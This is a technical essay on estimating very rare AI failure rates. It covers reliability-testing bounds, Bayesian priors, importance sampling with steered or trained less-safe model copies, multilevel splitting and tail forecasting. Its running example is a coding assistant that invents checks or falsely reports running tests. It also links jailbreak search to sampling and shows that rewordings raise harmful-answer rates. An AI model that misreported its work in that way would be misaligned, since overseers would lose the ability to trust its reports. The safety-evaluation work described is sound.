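Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system exactly at that limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Reaching 95% confidence would require a failure-free test three times as long.

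The requirement itself was defensible. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one failure per 10⁹ hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

One proposed way around the problem was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. A tester would then need to measure only the much higher failure rates of the individual versions. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs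 are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Multiplying the miss rates of several AI safeguards to estimate how often they all miss also assumes that they fail independently.

Testing whether versions fail independently raises the original problem again. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and simultaneous failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no simultaneous failures. Someone who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

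*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. It calculates that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

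Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system to be tested at once. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model, which makes models easier to test in this respect. But because copies are cheap, models are also used heavily, which lowers the failure rate per response that the public can tolerate.

As testing gets easier, other doubts also become more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the judge can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the equipment would report a clean run whatever the model did, more tests cannot raise confidence to 99.9% unless other evidence supports the claim. The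 limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and they rejected the idea that their argument implied a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴.

### Evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about a model before they start, but the bounds so far don't use that knowledge. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives the probability of the event people care about, which a confidence level does not.

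One convenient prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and b, which represents earlier evidence as if it were b clean tests. After n actual clean tests, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)) with 95% probability, so the prior saves almost exactly b tests. A bound of 10⁻⁵ requires b + n to be about 300,000.

| Value of the prior, in clean tests | 95% bound before testing | Clean tests still needed for 10⁻⁵ |
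|---|---|---|
| 1 (all rates equally likely) | 95% | about 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 200,000 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100,000 |
| 290,000 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ | about 9,600 |

The tester in the last row runs only 3% as many tests, but was already 95% sure that the rate was below 1.03 × 10⁻⁵, so the test lowered the bound by only 3%. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which someone wants to be able to say that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. With the simplest version of their prior, that person must already believe, before testing, that the program has a 50% chance of running for 999,000 hours without failing.

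Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability, and then sees it run for some time without failure, should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. After 300,000 clean responses, the observer should therefore put the probability of a failure in the next 300,000 at about one half. A service that produces a billion responses a day produces 300,000 in 26 seconds.

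A strong prior needs its own evidence, and a developer might point to a record of safe models built in the same way. If all n earlier models met the target, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next model still has about an 8% chance of missing the target. This calculation assumes that the new model is comparable to the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. It would also usually be unclear whether the earlier models had met a target as low as 10⁻⁵.

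In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good development practice is better evidence that a system has no faults than that its failure rate is below some particular number. This calls for a different kind of prior, one that gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose three reviewers agree that the coding assistant either never invents a check or does so in one session in 10,000. They give the second possibility probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. After 10,000 clean sessions, those probabilities fall to 0.4%, 4% and 27%, so the reviewers still disagree widely. After 100,000 clean sessions, all three would put the probability below 0.01%. But 30,000 clean sessions are enough to exclude that failure rate with 95% confidence without any prior.

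## Importance sampling: making failures common, then correcting for it

Certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by counting takes about three billion tests without a failure, most of them on inputs where the model was unlikely to fail. Importance sampling needs fewer tests because the tester draws them from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, that makes failures more common. The tester then gives each failure less weight to correct for how much more likely the proposal made it.

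Suppose that one task in 1,000 has a slow test suite, and that the coding assistant invents a check in 1% of sessions on those tasks and never on others. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁵, so 3,000 ordinary sessions would contain no failure about 97% of the time. Suppose the tester instead draws slow tasks half the time. About 1,500 of the 3,000 sessions then involve slow tests, and about 15 contain an invented check. Slow tasks came up 500 times as often as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 15 ÷ 500 ÷ 3,000, which is 10⁻⁵.

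### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let P(x) be the probability of drawing x from the test distribution, and q(x) the probability of drawing it from the proposal. (The small q has nothing to do with the deployment distribution Q.) Let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = E_q[ (P(x)/q(x)) · f(x) ],

where E_q means the average over draws from the proposal. The factor P(x)/q(x) is the density ratio, or how many times likelier x is under the test distribution than under the proposal. For a slow task in the example, it is 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. The tester draws n samples from the proposal, adds up the density ratios of the failures and divides by n.

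The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), so it works only if q(x) is above zero for every failure that P can produce, which is called the support condition. If the proposal never drew Python projects, the estimate would miss every failure on them, however many samples the tester took. If the condition holds, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p, though a single estimate can still be far off.

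The ideal proposal draws nothing but failures, in the same proportions as P does:

q*(x) = P(x) f(x) / p.

Every draw then has a density ratio of exactly p, so one sample gives the right answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but a good proposal approximates it by making failures common and raising the probability of every failure by about the same factor.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of an estimate into two parts that correspond to these two aims. In slightly different notation, their formula is

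(standard error / p)² = (1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ].

Here r is the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure, and D measures how uneven the density ratios are among those failures (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With ordinary sampling, D is zero and r is just p, so a 10% standard error at p = 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹¹ samples. If half the draws from a proposal are failures and their density ratios are equal, it takes 100 samples, however small p is. In the slow-test example, r is 0.5% and D is zero, which gives a standard error of 26%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million sessions to match that.

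Moving the proposal further from the target usually raises r but also tends to raise D. This is a particular problem with text, because the density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios at every token. Suppose that at each token drawn from the proposal, the ratio is either 1.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The ratio for the whole response still averages 1, but its variance is about 0.5 after 10 tokens, 50 after 100 tokens and 10¹⁷ after 1,000. A few responses then dominate the estimate. For a long coding session, a usable proposal therefore has to leave the probabilities of most tokens nearly unchanged.

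### Reweighting inputs or responses

In these formulas, x can be an input or a response, and the choice determines which rate the tester gets. Wu and Hilton reweight inputs, which gives the failure rate p over a distribution of inputs. Their model always picks its most likely token, so only the input is random. Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and reweight the model's responses, which gives that query's elicitation probability e(x). To get a failure rate from this method, a tester has to repeat it on many queries drawn from P and average the results.

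The two also require different information. To reweight inputs, a tester must know how probable each input is under P. That is easy when a script generates the inputs, and possible when a language model writes them, because the model assigns a probability to each token. But nobody can calculate the probability of a real user's message, so a tester with recorded traffic can at most reweight categories whose frequencies are known, such as slow and fast test suites. Reweighting responses requires the token probabilities of the model under test, and most ways of building the proposal also require access to its weights. A developer has both, but an outside auditor who can only send messages and read replies has neither.

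### Two samplers for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton's experiment compared estimates with known rates, which is rarely possible. They used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, fragments of Python code and a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and recorded how often each token was the model's top choice. They picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, ordinary sampling would miss a one-in-a-million event 94% of the time.

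Their first sampler, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), chooses the token at each position of the input separately. It works as follows.

1. Start with the proposal equal to the test distribution, and draw a batch of 256 inputs.
2. For every position and every possible token, use the model's gradient to estimate how much that token would raise the target's logit (the score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). Average these estimates over the batch, and blend them with those from earlier batches.
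3. Build a new proposal by multiplying each token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is its averaged estimate and T is a setting that controls how far the proposal departs from the original. Rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to one.
4. Draw the next batch from the new proposal, and repeat until there have been 256 batches.
5. Calculate an importance sampling estimate from each batch, using the proposal that produced it, and average them all.

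ITGIS treats positions separately, so it can't favor combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, changing either position alone won't capture that.

The second sampler, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores whole inputs. Its proposal distribution is proportional to P(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible, so MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs.

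1. Start from a random input.
2. Pick a position at random and suggest a new token for it, favoring tokens that are common under P and that the gradient suggests would raise the logit.
3. Accept or reject the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs, in the long run, as often as the proposal distribution requires. After a rejection, the walk stays where it is for that step.
4. Run 32 walks side by side, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and keep the next 2,048.
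5. Average the density ratios of the failures. The formula gives the proposal only up to a constant factor, so estimate that factor from the same samples.

Step 2 comes from an algorithm for searching for jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training). Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if you can calculate its density ratios.

The score for each estimate is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true rate and p̂ is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero, and higher scores are worse. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4, because underestimates give false reassurance and are penalized more heavily. The table gives each method's average score over the eight distributions. The two "logit" methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without searching for a failing input.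 The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat the other methods on average at every model size. But even the best score for the largest model, 1.48, is equivalent to an estimate about four times too low or 11 times too high. Scores also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS did better on the fill-in-the-blanks prompt, scoring 0.55 against 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS did better on Spanish text, scoring 1.66 against 2.19. A tester who didn't know the true rates would have had trouble telling which method to trust.

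The scores also make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, which would have scored infinitely badly, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using a correction curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Someone estimating the rate of a real failure would have no true rates to fit a curve to. The "true" rates were also uncertain at the low end, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

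*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, mentions more advanced samplers that might have done better. The researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in methods that don't need a failing input. They also acknowledge that a single unwanted token is an unrealistic failure, because a simple filter could block it.

### A less safe copy of the model

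Angell and colleagues deal with failures that only a whole response can reveal, such as a harmful answer to a harmful request. They sample from a copy of the model that they steer towards compliance by adjusting its internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but also more text that the original model would rarely write, which makes the density ratios erratic.

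They therefore keep the proposal closer to the original model in two ways. They can blend the two models' probabilities at every token, or use the steered copy only for the opening and the original for the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the original give each token the same probability, so the density ratio stops changing. They choose the settings by sampling with many random combinations on a tenth of the queries and keeping the one closest to the ideal proposal.

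Estimates from 1,000 samples of the steered copy generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the original, across 313 harmful requests and five open models. The researchers estimated that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across all their tests. They also measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling helped more with flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

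These comparisons can't validate very small estimates. The lowest nonzero rate that 10,000 samples can show is 10⁻⁴, and the researchers left out queries for which the samples contained no harmful response. But some of their published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Microsoft's Phi-4. That figure depends entirely on the steered copy having found the main ways Phi-4 could fail.

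In all five models, including the one in the earlier example, more queries produced a harmful response in 10,000 samples than in one greedy response. The increase was smallest for Olmo 3 7B, where the share of queries with a harmful response rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these increases could come from errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, a query that never produces a harmful response still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples.

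False alarms can distort an importance sampling estimate even more. Suppose the true elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the steered copy gives a harmful answer half the time. A typical harmful answer then has a density ratio of about 0.0002, but a refusal has a ratio of about 2 because the copy refuses less often than the original does. If the judge mislabels one refusal as harmful in 500 samples, that error adds 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true value. People should therefore recheck flagged responses with large density ratios before relying on the estimate.

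Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not designed to trick the model under test, but they often changed the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average risk would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the risk with the original wording.

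Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each original and 100 to its worst rewording. With the worst rewordings, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5. A precise elicitation probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails when people phrase the same request in their own words.

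### Training the proposal

Steering needs examples of the behavior, both to work out the adjustment and to choose the settings. A tester may have no examples of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Iterative Unalignment, a method Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids this problem by training the proposal.

They start with a copy of the model and draw 128 responses from it. At first, none of the responses is likely to be a failure, so yes-or-no labels would provide no training signal. The researchers therefore use a surrogate, a score that rises smoothly as the copy gets closer to producing the failure. If the failure is using a certain word, the surrogate can be the average log-probability that the copy gives that word at each step. They adjust the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. They do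 this 300 times in all, drawing new responses each time.

During training, the penalty automatically increases when the density ratios become too uneven and decreases when they are even enough. After training, the researchers freeze the copy and draw fresh responses for the estimate.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), using 319 events. Most of the events were the appearance of one particular token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens, which made the true rates unusually easy to measure. At every step, a model assigns a probability to every token, including the ones it doesn't pick. The researchers added up the target's probability at each step until it first appeared, so every ordinary response gave them information about the rate, even if the target never appeared. For one event with a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, a million responses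 were enough to estimate the true rate with a standard error of under 1%.

For GPT-2 events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes a lot of computing time, but even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computing time than ordinary sampling. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

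The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When a response had to contain three given words in any order, the method needed at best one-eleventh of the computation of ordinary sampling, and for events more common than about one in 20,000, training used more computation than it saved. The method also generally saved less on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2. An invented check in a long coding session is a far more complicated event than any of these, and someone would have to devise a surrogate for it.

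In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building a proposal. They regularly shift their effort towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event.

### A region the proposal misses

A surrogate or a steered copy reflects somebody's idea of how the model might fail. If the model can also fail in a different way, importance sampling can give a precise but badly wrong estimate.

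Suppose the coding assistant's failures fall into two regions. Region A, failures on tasks with slow test suites, has probability 10⁻⁵ under P. Region B, failures in sessions where the test program crashes without an error message, has probability 10⁻⁴. The true failure rate is therefore 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The tester knows about the slow tests but not the crashes, so the proposal draws from region A half the time and from region B once in 100 million draws.

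The tester takes 10,000 samples. About 5,000 fall in region A, each with a density ratio of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that any fall in region B is one in 10,000. The estimate is therefore almost always about 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 1% calculated from the samples, even though the true rate is 11 times higher.

The support condition holds here, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs equals the true rate. One run in 10,000 includes a failure in region B. That failure has a density ratio of 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁸, or 10,000, which raises the run's estimate to about 1. But the tester has only one run, and the standard error calculated from it, 10⁻⁷, is about 100,000 times smaller than the estimator's true standard error of 0.01.

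The usual diagnostics would not reveal the problem. The density ratios of the observed failures are all equal, which normally indicates an excellent proposal. Another check is whether the density ratios of all the draws, failures or not, average about 1. Missing region B lowers that average by only 0.0001, but it typically varies by about 0.01 by chance. Yang and colleagues warn that in their own method, too, the observed density ratios can't establish that the proposal covers failures the tester hasn't found.

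Ordinary sampling would have done better in this case. Ten thousand plain draws from P would include at least one failure about two times in three, most likely from region B. One safeguard is to draw half the samples from P and half from the proposal, and to calculate density ratios for the mixture. No ratio can then exceed 2, so no single draw can inflate the estimate much. But the 5,000 plain draws would still miss region B about 61% of the time, and they bound the rate of such unknown failures no more tightly than any other 5,000 tests would. Angell and colleagues' blending at every token gives weaker protection, because with an equal blend the ratio can still double at each token and could reach about 1,000 after ten tokens.

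### Lower bounds without assumptions, and upper bounds with them

Dividing an importance sampling estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on p with 95% confidence, however poor the proposal, as long as the judge is right and the density ratios are exact. The estimator is never negative, and its average is at most p because importance sampling can miss failures but can't create them, so it reaches 20 times p in at most 5% of runs. In the example with two regions, the bound would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is very loose but true.

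For a single query, Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Like Wadhwa and colleagues' BEAVER program, their method searches the tree of possible responses and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The bound doesn't need a confidence level, because that sum can't exceed the total probability of all harmful responses. They steer the search towards branches that are fairly probable and that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of known harmful text. If the steering is poor, the bound will be lower but still valid.

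With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search found harmful responses that ordinary sampling missed. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, at a randomness setting of 1.0, sampling found no harmful responses and gave a 95% interval of zero to 5.2% for their probability. The search showed that this probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Some other bounds were below 10⁻³⁰. Bounds that small show that a harmful response is possible but have little practical meaning. In most of the experiments, the judge only looked for words from a list, so a bound could also include harmless responses that contained a listed word.

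The bounds can be extremely loose even when failures are common. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B about tools for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, about 10% of sampled responses were harmful in one configuration (95% interval: 2.7% to 23.5%), but the proven lower bound was 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound was so low because the harmful probability was spread over a vast number of slightly different responses, and the search added up the probabilities of only a few.

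An upper bound depends on what we assume about failures the test didn't find. Suppose the tester draws slow tasks half the time, as in the first example, and sees no invented checks in 3,000 sessions. With 95% confidence, the assistant fails in at most 0.1% of sessions drawn this way. If it invents checks only on slow tasks, where the density ratio is 1/500, its failure rate under P is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. But if it might also invent them on fast tasks, where the ratio is about 2, the bound is 0.2%, which is worse than the 0.1% from 3,000 ordinary sessions. The thousandfold difference between these bounds comes from assuming that fast tasks are safe. To show by counting, with the same confidence, that the failure rate on fast tasks is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, the tester would need about 1.5 million fast-task sessions with no failures.

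## Reaching rare failures in stages, and extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing in the other sessions. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can measure this, for example by checking how likely an assistant was to claim falsely that it had run a test. Multilevel splitting starts from near misses and searches for failures in stages. Extreme-value forecasting fits a curve to the near misses and extrapolates to failures too rare to appear in the sample. Both methods produce estimates rather than guarantees, because a model can also fail in ways that the near misses don't reveal.

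### A small probability as a product of larger ones

The chance of tossing 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but nobody needs millions of attempts to work it out, because it is the product of 20 chances of one half. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, uses coin tosses to introduce the same idea for rare failures. The tester needs a score s(x) that rises as the model gets closer to failing, and a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on, the last of which is failure itself. Then

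p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[failure, given s ≥ the last level before it].

Suppose the coding assistant cannot run the tests for its tasks and always gives its most probable report. The score could be the log-probability of a report that claims the tests were run, minus that of the most probable honest report. The assistant falsely claims to have run the tests when the score reaches zero. Splitting then works as follows.

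1. Draw 1,000 tasks from P and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the highest-scoring tenth of the tasks reach.
3. Discard the other 900 tasks, and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Alter each copy in many small random steps. Accept or reject each step by a rule that keeps the tasks as varied as P would make them, and reject any step that takes the score below the level.
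5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the tasks are failures. Multiply that last share by 0.1 for every level passed on the way.

Kahn and Harris used an early form of splitting in the 1950s to study particle transmission. Structural engineers later developed it to estimate how likely an earthquake is to bring down a tall building or a bridge.

If the tester keeps a share h of N samples at each of K levels, the errors of the separate proportions add up to

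(standard error / p)² ≈ K · (1 − h) / (h · N).

If there are five levels, each reached from the one before with probability 0.1, the failure rate is 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples per level, or 5,000 in total, the squared relative standard error is 0.045, so the relative standard error is about 21%. Plain sampling needs about 2.2 million samples to be as precise.

The formula assumes that the sampler moves freely within each level, so that the copies end up unrelated to the tasks they came from. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, show that, with many samples, this is the smallest error the method can achieve, and that slow movement increases it. The figure of 5,000 also leaves out the runs needed to move the copies, since each attempted step requires running the model again. With ten steps per copy, the example takes about 41,000 runs. With 1,000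 steps, it takes about 4 million, which is worse than plain sampling. The method's advantage grows as failures get rarer. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, even 1,000 steps per copy would take only about 8 million runs, while plain sampling would need 12 billion for the same precision.

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that the estimate is right on average in the ideal case where the new samples at each level are exact random draws. Estimates from single runs can still be skewed. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) ran the method 500 times on a standard example and got estimates so skewed that an interval built from their mean and standard deviation would have meant little. An interval for the logarithm of the estimate made more sense.

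### From image classifiers to language models

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to neural networks. They mostly studied image classifiers, estimating how often random pixel changes, up to a fixed size, would change the network's answer. Their score was the network's highest output for any wrong answer minus its output for the right one.

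They also tested splitting where the truth was known, using a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide and 500 properties other researchers had specified for checking it. Formal proofs had shown that the network could violate 172 of these properties but not the other 328. Splitting, with 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per copy at each level, found violations of all 172. Plain sampling drew ten billion inputs for each property and still missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling.

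For the 328 safe properties, the levels would have kept moving towards failure without ever reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped a run once its running product fell below a chosen minimum, and recorded the probability as zero. A recorded zero does not prove that no failure exists. They warn that the method may find no failures when their total probability is below that minimum, which matters if an adversary is choosing the inputs.

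Splitting is harder to apply to text than to images because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel's brightness can. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu get around this by working with activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs. They use the models, input distributions and target tokens from Wu and Hilton's experiment. For each model and distribution, they run 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations from which the model computes its final token scores. They then fit a smooth probability distribution to these activations and apply splitting to that distribution, with 2,000 samples and 900 small steps per sample at each level. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the failure occurs when the score reaches zero.

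The result is therefore the probability of a failure under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability under P. Some activations the sampler reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe their figures as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as certified bounds.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Wu and Hilton's scoring formula is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why they needed their correction curve. Parulekar and Liu argue that known rates should serve only to grade the estimates, never to improve them first, and that the grade should be finite at zero and should state openly how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their loss for an estimate p̂ of a true rate p is

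p^(a − 2) · ∫ (t − p) / (t + c)^a dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The tiny constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and the exponent a sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At a = 1.5, the loss for an estimate ten times too low is about the same as for one ten times too high. At a = 2, it is nearly five times as large. Setting a = 2 and c = 0 gives the formula Wu and Hilton used. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods and 3 to 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks, where many false alarms may be acceptable.

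The table gives average losses over the eight distributions, for models with one, two and four layers. Lower is better.

| Method | a = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | a = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |
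| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

Without the correction curve, the two importance samplers fall from first place to last because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. The size of their losses depends heavily on c, which determines the penalty for a zero, but Parulekar and Liu varied c over four orders of magnitude and the main comparisons between the other two methods held. Splitting wins or roughly ties when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. Quadratic logit decomposition, which estimates the rate from the same activations without any search, wins when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful to a cautious auditor, but the estimate isn't an upper bound, because nothing limits how often or how far it falls short.

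Splitting's advantage was clearest for the rarest tokens, whose "true" rates are also the least certain. When the researchers dropped tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times in the reference samples, splitting no longer always did best, especially on the two-layer model. It also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition.

On strings of hexadecimal characters, a few of its estimates were more than 1,000 times too low, although the usual checks found no problem with the sampler's movement. The fitted distribution caused these errors. In a test on 12 hexadecimal targets, a fit with the thin tails of a normal distribution made 11 of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. The heavier-tailed fit used in the main experiments produced one error that large, and a fit with still heavier tails produced none. Repeating a run would not have exposed the problem,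 because runs for the same token agreed closely whether or not they were right.

### A score that gives no warning

Splitting selects samples by their score, so it can only find failures that the score leads to. Breitung constructed cases in which the score is misleading. In one, a failure occurs if either of two variables grows too large. At moderate values, the score improves much faster along the variable that is less likely to cause a failure, so the samples concentrate in that direction, and after a few levels hardly any remain near the more likely failures. A run that ended with only the less likely failures would give a failure probability about 110 times too low.

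The score may also not rise before a failure. Suppose the coding assistant invents a check whenever a project contains a certain configuration file, found in one project in 10,000, and nothing about other projects brings it closer to doing so. The first 1,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of including such a project, the same as any plain sample of that size. If they don't include one, the later stages concentrate on tasks that score high for some other reason, such as a slow test suite, and could find the file only by chance. The run might still end with an estimate that looks sound but covers only the other failures.

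### Forecasting the riskiest query

Splitting builds new inputs that come closer to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, instead extrapolates from existing queries. The team measures the elicitation probability e(x) of each query in a small test, then forecasts the largest e(x) among many more queries.

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a growing number of independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into one of only three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the kind called Gumbel, and apply it to a score

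ψ = −ln(−ln e).

The score is about −2.6 when e is one in a million and about 0.4 when e is one half. The score has no upper limit, so any forecast of it converts to a probability below 1.

Far enough out in a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. If S(ψ) is that share, then

ln S(ψ) ≈ b − mψ.

Jones and colleagues fit b and m to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives (ln n + b)/m, the score that one query in n should exceed.

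Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁴, and that the line passes through both. A tenfold increase in the number of queries then changes the exponent from −4 to −3. Because the line is straight on this scale, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by three quarters again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−1.69, or 2%.

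Jones and colleagues give only a suggestive argument for expecting a Gumbel tail. They compare picking the worst of n queries to training a model for longer, which is known to reduce its errors along a predictable curve. The forecasts are stronger evidence for a Gumbel tail.

### Three measures of risk, and how the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

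- The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is 1 − Π(1 − e(xᵢ)), the probability of at least one failure when the model responds once to each query. Averaged over random draws of the queries, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, so it is the measure most closely tied to the failure rate.

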